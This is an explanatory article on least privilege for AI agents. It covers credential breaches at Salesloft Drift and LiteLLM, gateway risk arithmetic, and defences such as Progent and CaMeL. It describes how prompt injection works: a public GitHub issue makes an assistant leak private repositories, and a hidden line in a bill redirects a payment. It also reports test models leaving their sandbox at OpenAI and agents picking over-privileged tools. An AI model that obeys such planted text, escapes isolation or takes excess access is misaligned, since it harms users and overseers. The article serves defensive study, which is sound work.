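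According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and copied code and secrets stored there. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. In September, Salesloft had still not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, CyberScoop reported.

From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They work for Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. The attacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were valid. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The Hacker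 News (2025) later reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* names Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks among them, all of which sell security products.

The attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, which Larsen and colleagues consider the main purpose of the theft. Some companies found their own customers' secrets in support tickets. Drift therefore gave access to more than its list of permissions suggested, because anyone who could read a ticket could also use a key pasted into it.

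A sales chatbot plausibly needs to look up a visitor's company and record a new sales lead, but it has no obvious need to read every support ticket. One query that Google published would return up to 10,000 support cases at once. Drift's access to email was narrower. On 9 August the attacker used Drift's tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts individually connected to Drift were at risk, and the attacker could not use the tokens to open other mailboxes at the same company.

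The tokens also worked from any internet address. Drift's requests came from a known list of addresses, while some of the attacker's came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A customer that accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses would have refused those requests. The restriction would have been less effective against an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's cloud environment.

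Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. At first, Salesloft believed that customers without the Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Google's researchers advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the tokens connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and many other applications.

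An intermediary makes some repairs easier. Salesloft could cancel all the OAuth tokens centrally, whereas customers who had connected a service with an ordinary key had to cancel the key themselves. But every customer depended on Salesloft to repair Drift. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, and the chatbot disappeared from customers' websites. Salesforce had also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance there and confirmed that Salesloft had kept it technically separate from Drift.

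### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. Developers can install it as a library inside an application or run it as a gateway, a server that receives requests from many applications and forwards them to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The gateway keeps the providers' keys in one database, so an attacker who breaches that server gets all of them, as PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains.

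LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most developers install Python packages. The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. SOCRadar (2026) adds that it took keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it could run whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Many victims might not have known they had LiteLLM, because other popular AI packages install it automatically.

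The attackers got in through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

A scanner only needs to read the code it checks, but LiteLLM ran every step of its build process in one shared environment, where any program could read the long-lived passwords for publishing new versions. LiteLLM had also not fixed which version of the Trivy scanner to use, so the build process ran a compromised release that could read those passwords, and nobody reviewed the change. Google's open-source security team also names the Trivy scan as the cause in OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026).

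LiteLLM says the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says at least two hours. Sonatype also reports three million downloads a day. At an even rate, that is about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 250,000 in two hours, though some would have been older, safe versions. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used a fixed list of package versions.

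In August, a 153-gigabyte collection of stolen credentials appeared. CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) links it to more than 2,000 organisations. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, puts the figure at 2,500 and describes the credentials as possibly exposed. Neither number is a count of confirmed break-ins. According to SOCRadar, the exposure began before the packages reached PyPI, so some of the credentials may come from the wider attack on Trivy's users.

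LiteLLM responded by separating tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments. It also began replacing its permanent publishing passwords with short-lived credentials, and signing releases so that users could check where they came from.

### The second LiteLLM attack

Seven months later, attackers published another malicious version through the rebuilt process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an experimental platform for coding agents. The platform only needed to open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone else can review. But LiteLLM had given it a token from the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation, with control over every repository.

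On 27 May, an employee accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and take the owner's token. If the key had expired after 90 days, it would have stopped working in August.

The attacker used the owner's token to collect more credentials, including those of two engineers, and then tried to change the code that publishes releases. The rules on who could approve changes blocked this at first, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Publishing also normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish, and the attacker had tokens for two. Requiring two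 people's approval gives little protection if one of them can remove the requirement, and Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the publishing rule even if the company hadn't relaxed it.

The official process built and signed the malicious version on 21 October, so the signature correctly showed where it came from but not that it was safe. This time the official container images were affected too, although PyTorchKR reports that a separate registry for business customers was not. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), the malware copied provider keys directly from the gateway's database. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models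 could be used with stolen Amazon credentials. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

| Holder of the credentials | Access it had | Access it needed | How long the credentials worked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Customers' sales and support records, some mailboxes, other connected services | Probably looking up a visitor's company and adding a lead | Salesforce tokens: at least 12 days after the theft of data began, until revoked | New credentials, minimum privileges, isolated connections to other services, no personal access tokens for GitHub |
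| LiteLLM's build environment | Passwords for publishing packages and containers, readable at every step | Publishing rights for the final step only | Long-lived, until replaced | Isolated steps, short-lived credentials, fixed versions of tools |
| LiteLLM's agent platform | Control of every GitHub repository | Opening pull requests in chosen repositories | Master key: at least 136 days after exposure | LiteLLM began revoking every token and removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation |
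| A customer's LiteLLM gateway | Every provider key in its database | Keys for the models in use, with spending limits | Usually until someone cancels them | LiteLLM told affected customers to replace every credential the machine could reach |

### When a gateway is safer than separate keys

Suppose a company has 20 applications that each use the same five model providers. If each application connects directly with its own keys, the company needs 20 × 5 = 100 keys. With a gateway, each application needs one key for the gateway, and the gateway needs one for each provider, for a total of 20 + 5 = 25.

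If one application's access to one provider counts as one unit, the company has 100 units to protect. A breach of a directly connected application exposes five units. A stolen gateway key does only as much harm as the exposure of one unit, assuming the gateway limits what each application can request and spend. A breach of the gateway itself exposes all 100 units.

Let p be the chance that any given application suffers a breach in a year, and g the chance that the gateway does. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, the average yearly losses are:

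Direct connections: 20 × p × 5 = 100p

Gateway: 20 × p × 1 + 100g = 20p + 100g

The gateway has the lower average loss when g is less than 0.8p. It therefore has to be somewhat safer than a single application, but not 20 times safer. If each application has a 5% chance of a breach, the break-even point for the gateway is 4%:

| Chance of a gateway breach | Average loss, direct connections | Average loss, gateway |
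|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 units | 2 units |
| 4% | 5 units | 5 units |
| 10% | 5 units | 11 units |

A company can give its gateway more attention than it could give 20 applications, but attackers have more reason to target the gateway. Its code can also have flaws. A week before the October attack, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several in LiteLLM and told users to install the fixes immediately.

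The benefit depends entirely on the limits. If a stolen gateway key gives the same access as the five provider keys it replaced, the average loss with the gateway is 100p + 100g, which is higher than with direct connections whenever g is above zero. This calculation leaves out that the gateway might still help the company notice misuse and cancel a key sooner.

Risks can also differ greatly when average losses are equal. At the break-even point, the company with direct connections has a 64% chance of at least one breach in a year, but loses only five units in each. The company with the gateway has a 4% chance of losing everything at once. If it considers losing 100 units at once three times as bad as losing them separately, the gateway is the better choice only if its chance of a breach is below about 1.3%.

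These figures assume that the applications fail independently. Separate keys give little protection when the applications holding them share vulnerable code. If all 20 had installed the malicious LiteLLM library in March, one attack could have exposed all 100 keys, even without a gateway.

A company could also run four gateways for five applications each. It would need 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 keys, and a breach of one gateway would expose 25 units. If each gateway is as likely to be breached as the single one, the average loss stays the same, but the company is much less likely to lose everything at once. It should stagger the gateways' updates, since one malicious release could otherwise compromise all four together.

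### Removing access or moving it

Shared services can also be single points of failure inside an AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment through a shared internal service and gained access to systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter restrictions on internet access and further controls on access to model weights. It also built network controls intended to prevent a single compromised workload or supporting service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. The wider response, which included pausing some training, delayed its frontier research at significant cost.

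Removing a component reduces risk when its access is removed too. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a Python package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it sent requests to Mistral directly and had never installed the package. LiteLLM depended on one fewer outside program, and no other component had to take over the package's access.

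Moving access into an intermediary concentrates risk unless the intermediary gives each user less access than before. A gateway can do this by restricting an application to one model and a daily spending limit, but not by giving every application the same unrestricted key. The gateway's administrators need limits too, because anyone who can change its rules can use all the access it holds. The October attack on LiteLLM succeeded through an account with that kind of power, even though the company had already isolated its build steps.

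## A coding assistant with one broad GitHub token

A programmer who connects a coding assistant to GitHub can give it a token with far more access than it needs, as LiteLLM did with its agent platform. Such a token can cause harm even if nobody steals it.

### The demonstration by Invariant Labs

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test by the security company Invariant Labs on a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through GitHub's MCP server, which offers GitHub's functions to agents as tools. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for the assistant. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the assistant to look at the open issues. It read the private repositories and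 opened a pull request in the public one that revealed the owner's salary, plans to move to South America and details of private projects.

The fault was in the assistant's permissions. The owner had asked about the issues in one repository, but its credential could read all the owner's private repositories and write to the public one. Every request the assistant made was within the owner's rights, so GitHub had no reason to refuse. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the private data was accessible because the server works on the user's account. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching the server.

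Invariant Labs, which sells tools against such attacks, ran the test on its own demonstration account, so the result shows that the theft is possible but not how often it would succeed.

### Counting the authority

GitHub's older "classic" tokens carry scopes, which are broad categories of access. With the "repo" scope, an assistant can use about 40 of the MCP server's tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. Parkinson and colleagues based this count on the server's August 2026 version. Summarising one repository's issues takes two read-only tools on that repository.

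For a user with 50 repositories, the token allows up to 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and 800 of them can change something. The task needs only two combinations. The true total is somewhat lower than 2,000 because some tools do not act on a single repository.

GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, which expire and work only in the repositories the user selects. The user can set each permission to no access, read, or read and write. A token can, for example, give access to issues but not to code. The table compares four tokens that the owner of the Pacman game could have used.

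| Token | Private repositories | Pacman repository | What an attacker could do through an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, repo scope | Read and write | Read and write | Publish private files; tamper with any repository |
| Fine-grained, issues in Pacman only | No access | Read issues | Distort the summary |
| Fine-grained, all of Pacman | No access | Read and write | Tamper with the game's code |
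| Fine-grained, read-only everywhere | Read | Read | Bring private files into the chat, and steal them if another tool can send them out |

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The theft required a combination of three kinds of access, which *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named three weeks after the demonstration. An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. GitHub's server provided all three. Users can also create the same combination by using separate tools together, and then no single vendor can fix it. Data can reach an attacker through a loaded image as well as a web link, so both routes need to be blocked.

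Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule with wider categories. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The owner of the Pacman game could have followed the rule by making the token read-only, limiting it to the public repository, or showing the assistant only issues from trusted people. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems.

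Both ideas explain the Pacman theft well, but they miss other kinds of harm. The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it does not cover an attacker who uses an issue to plant harmful code in the public game. The Rule of Two covers this only if the team counts the public repository as a sensitive system, which it should, since other people run the code. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the rule's diagram as labeling every pair of properties "Safe". In the accompanying text, however, Meta warns that the rule does not deal with excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

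Neither idea limits how much access an agent has. An agent that reads only trusted text could have write access to all 50 repositories and still follow the Rule of Two, even though one mistake could damage any of them. The two ideas also don't help when someone steals the token, as happened at LiteLLM.

Applying the rule only within a single session leaves another gap. Suppose an assistant reads public issues in one session and saves notes that include an attacker's instructions. In a later session with access to private code, the assistant trusts those notes. Each session appears to follow the rule, but the attack succeeds. Parkinson and colleagues build the rule into their design and acknowledge that it cannot track data passed to an unrelated party.

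The Rule of Two also prevents useful work from being done without supervision. A maintainer might want an assistant to read a stranger's bug report, find the cause in private code and publish a fix, which requires all three properties. So does Meta's example of an email assistant that reads new messages, searches the inbox and replies. Meta suggests letting it write only to trusted recipients, or having a person check each draft, but admits that this suits background jobs poorly. Parkinson and colleagues consider moving private code into a public repository after the session has read untrusted text. Their design would require the owner to approve an exception, or a trusted process to clean the material and hand it to a separate session.

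Invariant Labs proposed a simpler rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the assistant from opening the private repositories after reading the public issue. But it would also block a harmless change across two public repositories, and an attacker could still tamper with the code in a single repository. Policy systems that narrow access for each task are meant to avoid such blanket bans.

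### Why people grant broad tokens

Suppose the programmer does create a token that can only read issues in one repository. The next task is to fix a failing build, so the assistant has to read and change the code. The task after that is in another repository. The programmer can edit the token each time or create one that covers all three tasks. With the combined token, the assistant can change code in both repositories even when it is only summarising issues. A programmer who expects more tasks next week has an obvious reason to select every repository at once.

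Organisations can add a further delay by requiring an owner to approve fine-grained tokens, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. Only a classic token can write to a public repository that belongs to neither the user nor an organisation the user has joined, so people who contribute to other people's open-source projects may need this broader kind. GitHub's instructions for the MCP server tell users to enable the permissions they "feel comfortable granting".

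Software could do some of this work. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub, can already obtain tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. In their simulated build fix, which uses made-up numbers, an assistant that requested write access only after finding the fault held it for six minutes, compared with 20 if it had requested it at the start.

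### What the measurements of excess access show

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 99.8% of GitHub workflows have too much access. A workflow is a set of automated jobs, such as testing new code, and GitHub gives each job a temporary token. The researchers collected 447,238 workflow files and found that only about 900 (0.2%) included the field that sets the token's permissions. They counted the rest as over-privileged because GitHub's default at the time allowed them to write to the repository.

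The researchers did not measure what each workflow needed. Some workflows must write to the repository, for instance to publish a release, and the sample favoured these because the researchers searched for repositories where GitHub's automation account had been active. GitHub had also introduced the permissions field only in April 2021, about three months before the data ended (GitHub, 2021). The same update let owners choose a read-only default in a repository's settings, which would not appear in the workflow files. The study therefore shows that very few developers had overridden a broad default, but not that 99.8% of workflows could have done their work with less access.

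In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for workflows in new organisations and repositories but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). Four months later, it reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they did not need, and released a tool that recommends the minimum permissions (GitHub, 2023).

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025, since updated with data from October 2026) used a stricter definition. A job consists of steps, many of which run other developers' code, and every step gets all of the job's permissions. *Granite* counted a job as over-privileged if any step had a permission that only another step needed. Using a database of what common steps require, it estimated that this applied to 5,986 of 12,915 jobs (46.3%) in popular repositories. A job can fail this test even if its developer set its permissions carefully,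 so the drop from 99.8% does not show that developers have improved.

They then ran 39 of the jobs they had flagged and found excess permissions in 38. In 24 of those, the excess only let steps read public information, but the other 14 had a more serious problem. In March 2025, attackers exploited such shared permissions when they took over a popular step that lists changed files and made it print credentials in public logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories. Granite, the researchers' own system, keeps the real token away from the steps and checks each request against the permissions of the step that made it. It made steps 7.9% slower on average.

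Agents also choose more access than they need when they have the option. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones. Any one of the six tools could do the job, but the researchers made the narrow ones return temporary errors. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the narrow ones. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

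Showing the model each tool's privilege level helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the tasks with eight models and found that showing privilege levels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. In most models, it mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, and the best combination raised the share of tasks completed without a broad tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. A narrow token is more reliable because GitHub rejects requests that exceed the token's permissions, whatever tool the model chooses.

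### What GitHub and assistant makers have changed

In August 2025, GitHub introduced a check that blocks passwords and keys in the MCP server's calls to public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The salary and travel plans in the demonstration would probably have passed it, since they do not look like credentials.

In December, GitHub (2025) let users enable individual tools, so someone who needs two tools from different groups no longer has to load all 27 in those groups. Enabling fewer tools limits what the assistant can do, but not which repositories it can reach. A single tool for reading files can still open every private repository if the token allows it.

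The same update made the server remove invisible characters and hidden text from issues by default, though an attacker can still write instructions in plain view. It also added an optional lockdown mode, which withholds text in public repositories unless its author has permission to change the repository's code. Lockdown mode would have kept the attacker's issue from the assistant, but it also withholds genuine bug reports written by strangers, which are a main reason to have a public issue list.

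Lockdown mode had a flaw when several people shared one server. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) explains that versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 used the first user's credentials to check authors' permissions for everyone, so the checks could return wrong results.

Since January 2026, according to GitHub (2026), the server has hidden tools that a classic token cannot use. This makes little difference for a token with the repo scope, which can use most of the tools. The change is more useful for people who sign in to GitHub's hosted server through OAuth, because the server can request additional scopes when a task needs them. For its automated agent workflows, GitHub recommends a fine-grained token with read permissions that match the user's tools, but it still offers "All repositories" as an option.

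OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. Anthropic has reduced how often its coding assistant, Claude Code, asks for approval. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Claude Code's auto mode, which skips many permission prompts, is now the default on three plans. A GitHub token still allows the same actions, so a broad token becomes riskier when people review fewer of the assistant's actions.

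## Rules enforced outside the model: Progent and CaMeL

A fine-grained GitHub token can confine an assistant to reading the issues in one repository, but many tasks need a narrower limit than a token can set. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a token that lets an agent make transfers but cannot limit it to sending Bob $100. Researchers have therefore built systems that sit between an agent and its tools and check the details of each request. Progent and CaMeL both do this, but they determine what a task needs at different times.

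Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay this month's water bill, which is in an email from the water company. The bill is for $80, and the company's account is on the user's list of saved payees. The assistant can search email, read the payee list and send money. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the bill to send $900 to a different account.

### How Progent checks a payment

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a paper they last revised in May 2026, control an agent through a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. With the water bill, a run might go like this:

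1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes the opening rules. It has not seen any email, so the attacker cannot have influenced it. The rules let the agent search for email from the water company, read the payee list and send money. They don't yet limit the recipient or the amount, because the request gave neither.
2. The agent reads the payee list, and the model tightens the payment rule so that only the water company's saved account can receive money.
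3. The agent reads the bill, and the model limits the payment to $80.
4. The hidden line persuades the agent to request a payment of $900 to the attacker. No rule allows this, so Progent blocks it and returns an error message. The agent can then pay the real bill.

Ordinary code makes the decision in step 4. It applies the rules that forbid a request before the rules that allow it, and blocks any request that no rule allows, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

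The model that changes the rules in steps 2 and 3 reads text that an attacker may have written, so Progent checks every change it proposes. Let A(P) be the set of all tool requests that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements of this kind, tests each proposal. Progent applies narrowings automatically and treats every other change as an expansion that needs approval. If the hidden line tricked the model into adding the attacker's account in step 3, the solver would detect an expansion.

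This protection depends on the opening rules. If the agent read the bill before the payee list, the payment rule would still accept any recipient, and the agent could pay the attacker immediately. The attacker could also trick the model into restricting payments to the attacker's account, which counts as a narrowing. Progent can ask a person to review the opening rules, and a careful reviewer would reject a payment rule that doesn't name the allowed recipients.

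### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Google Research released in 2025, settles the steps of a task before any model reads untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the water bill, the program might be:

```
email = search_emails(sender="billing@water.example")
amount = ask_reader(email, "What is the amount due?")
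account = find_payee("Water company")
send_money(account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The "ask_reader" line passes the email to a second language model, which answers the question but cannot use tools. The program contains only one payment, so the hidden line cannot add a second.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a fixed program protects the choice and order of the steps, but not the values that pass through them. The hidden line might still make the reading model return 900 instead of 80. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it. Here the account comes from the payee list and the amount from an email. Before the payment goes out, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

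If that policy accepts amounts from email, a forged bill can overcharge the user, although the money still goes to the water company. Requiring both values to come from trusted sources prevents this but also blocks genuine bills. ROPE, another system, applies a similar test without fixing the program in advance. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), it accepts a sensitive argument only if the value comes from the user, a source the user has authorised or an authoritative record about the user. A list of saved payees would probably qualify.

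The program can contain branches. For example, it might pay overdue bills immediately and schedule the others for later. Whoever wrote a bill can then choose which happens to it by changing the due date. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. Untrusted data can select only among paths that the planner wrote.

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Nobody can write a program for this task without reading the email. Progent can handle the request by expanding its rules after the agent has read the list, but someone then has to judge whether the new permissions reflect Alice's wishes or an attacker's.

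*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies another weakness in CaMeL. When a program fails, the planning model writes a new one using the error message. The message can depend on untrusted data, but CaMeL starts the new attempt as if nothing untrusted had influenced it. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce this risk, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough.

### The AgentDojo test

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and Slack services. The original version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. Each security case hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads during a task, such as an email or a file. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the test then checks the state of the simulated services, for example whether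 money has left an account, so no model has to judge the result. The test measures the share of attacks that succeed and the share of user tasks that the agent completes.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% when OpenAI's GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the rules, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. When the agent was Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent cannot stop them.

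GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist AgentDojo's attacks much better. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Ajar* that the test's standard attack no longer succeeded against their undefended agent, so a success rate of zero with a defence in place would not have shown that the defence worked. Newer models may still be vulnerable to other prompt injections, since AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024 and an attacker can write new ones.

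### Measuring the privilege a defence leaves open

Sharma and colleagues therefore measured what each defence would allow if an agent asked for it. Their tool, Ajar, steps through the correct solution to each AgentDojo task. At each step it offers the defence some calls that the task needs and many that it does not, for a total of 10,471 tests. Each unneeded call has a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether its effects can be undone and whether they reach other people or money. The score is:

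privilege left open = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all the unneeded calls offered

Suppose Ajar offers three unneeded calls: reading the wrong file (weight 1), checking the account balance (weight 1) and paying a stranger (weight 27). A defence that blocks only the payment scores 2/29, or 7%, while one that allows only the payment scores 27/29, or 93%.

In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a landlord's notice and raise a regular rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct change, but it would also have allowed a rent of 12,000, zero or 0.01. CaMeL refused all four amounts, including the correct one, presumably because the new amount came from the notice. Permission Assistant, which uses a language model to compare each proposed call with the user's request, allowed 1,200 and refused the other three.

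The table gives the results over all the tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules or programs or judging the calls. In AC4A, a model writes one policy at the start of each task. The last row shows a simple allowlist that names the tools each task needs but does not limit their arguments.

| Defence | Privilege left open | Needed calls allowed | Attacks it would permit | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
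|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Allowlist of tool names | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | Not tested | Not tested |

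The agent carrying out the tasks was Sonnet 5 for CaMeL and Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.5 for the other three defences. An attack counts as permitted if the defence would have allowed every call it needs, but whether the attack would then succeed depends on the agent.

The first four defences are too close to rank by how much privilege they leave open, because their margins of error overlap. They differ far more in usefulness. Progent and AC4A left nearly the same amount of privilege open, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. CaMeL would have permitted the fewest attacks of the five, but its agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it could without CaMeL. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as both planner and agent, CaMeL lowered completion only from 77.3% to 73.2%.

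How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on the type of task. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a separate test on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, in which CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policy checks on, about half its rate with them off. Banking tasks often require the agent to act on amounts or account numbers found in a file, and CaMeL's policies treat such values as untrusted.

Every defence in the table left less open than the allowlist of tool names, which supports checking arguments as well as tools. The defences could still improve a lot. Sharma and colleagues also wrote a list of exact arguments from the correct solutions, which left 0.2% open while allowing 91% of the needed calls. No real system knows the solution beforehand, but the result shows that tight rules can still allow useful work.

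These scores are limited because AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels for needed and unneeded calls. The rest depend on the researchers' rules. The researchers also did not measure the time or money needed to run the defences, all five of which call a language model. Progent needs one model call to write the opening rules, one after each tool request to decide whether the rules might need changing, and another whenever they might. A task with five tool requests adds between 6 and 11 model calls.

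### Rules from people and rules from models

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of managing Progent's rules, using GPT-4o throughout:

| How the rules change | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| A model writes them once, before the task begins | 2.5% |
| A model can also tighten them during the task | Below 1.0% |
| A model can tighten or expand them during the task | 1.0% |
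| A careful person reviews the opening rules and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from rules that a model wrote before it read anything untrusted. Letting the model update these rules afterwards helped the agent complete more tasks and, in this test, also made it safer. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's initial rules in the Ajar results, the privilege left open rose from 10.3% to 16.1% with Sonnet 5 and from 13.1% to 16.2% with Haiku 4.5. The frozen rules allowed about the same share of needed calls, so the updates had mainly removed permissions that the tasks did not need.

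Updates can also remove a permission too early. AgentDojo accepts the steps of many tasks in more than one order, and Ajar found 16 calls that Progent, with Sonnet 5, allowed in one valid order but refused in another.

If rules can change during a task, an attacker can try to influence them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent's model to loosen its rules. The solver detects any loosening, but this helps only if someone then refuses it. Progent's headline result, an attack success rate of 1.0%, comes from a setup that approved every expansion automatically, so the protection depended on the model's judgement. Shi and colleagues chose this setup as a worst case. They also tried attacks that told the model to permit more tools, and these raised the success rate only slightly.

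The 0% in the last row assumes a reviewer who never allows payments to unrestricted recipients and always notices a malicious address. Real users are less careful. Coding-agent users, for example, approved 93% of permission prompts. But Progent asks less often, since only 6% of its updates were expansions, and people tend to read rare prompts more carefully than frequent ones.

Rules that a model writes can also vary between runs. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the Progent test with identical input, 5% to 8% of the decisions changed. This would make it harder for a company to show an auditor what its agent is allowed to do.

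People can avoid that variation by writing the rules themselves. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which gives each agent, tool and database fixed labels and applies written rules to the path that information takes between them. No attack succeeded in the paper's tests, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an undefended one. The rules cover broad patterns, such as a guest's message leading an agent to open the front door, but nobody could write a fixed rule for this month's water bill before it arrived. A fixed rule could still restrict all payments to saved payees and cap each one at $200, and a model could set a tighter limit for each bill within that. Progent supports this combination by letting organisations add rules that a model-written rule cannot override. An attacker who fooled the model could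 then make it approve, at most, a $200 payment to a company the user already pays.

Another approach is to calculate which permissions to grant. MiniScope arranges permissions in a hierarchy, since permission to manage a mailbox includes permission to read it, and uses an optimisation program to find the set with the lowest penalty that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether that set is unique. For example, an agent could find the time of a meeting by reading either the user's calendar or the user's email. Neither permission includes the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which one to grant. The choice depends on the penalties that someone has assigned to calendars and email.

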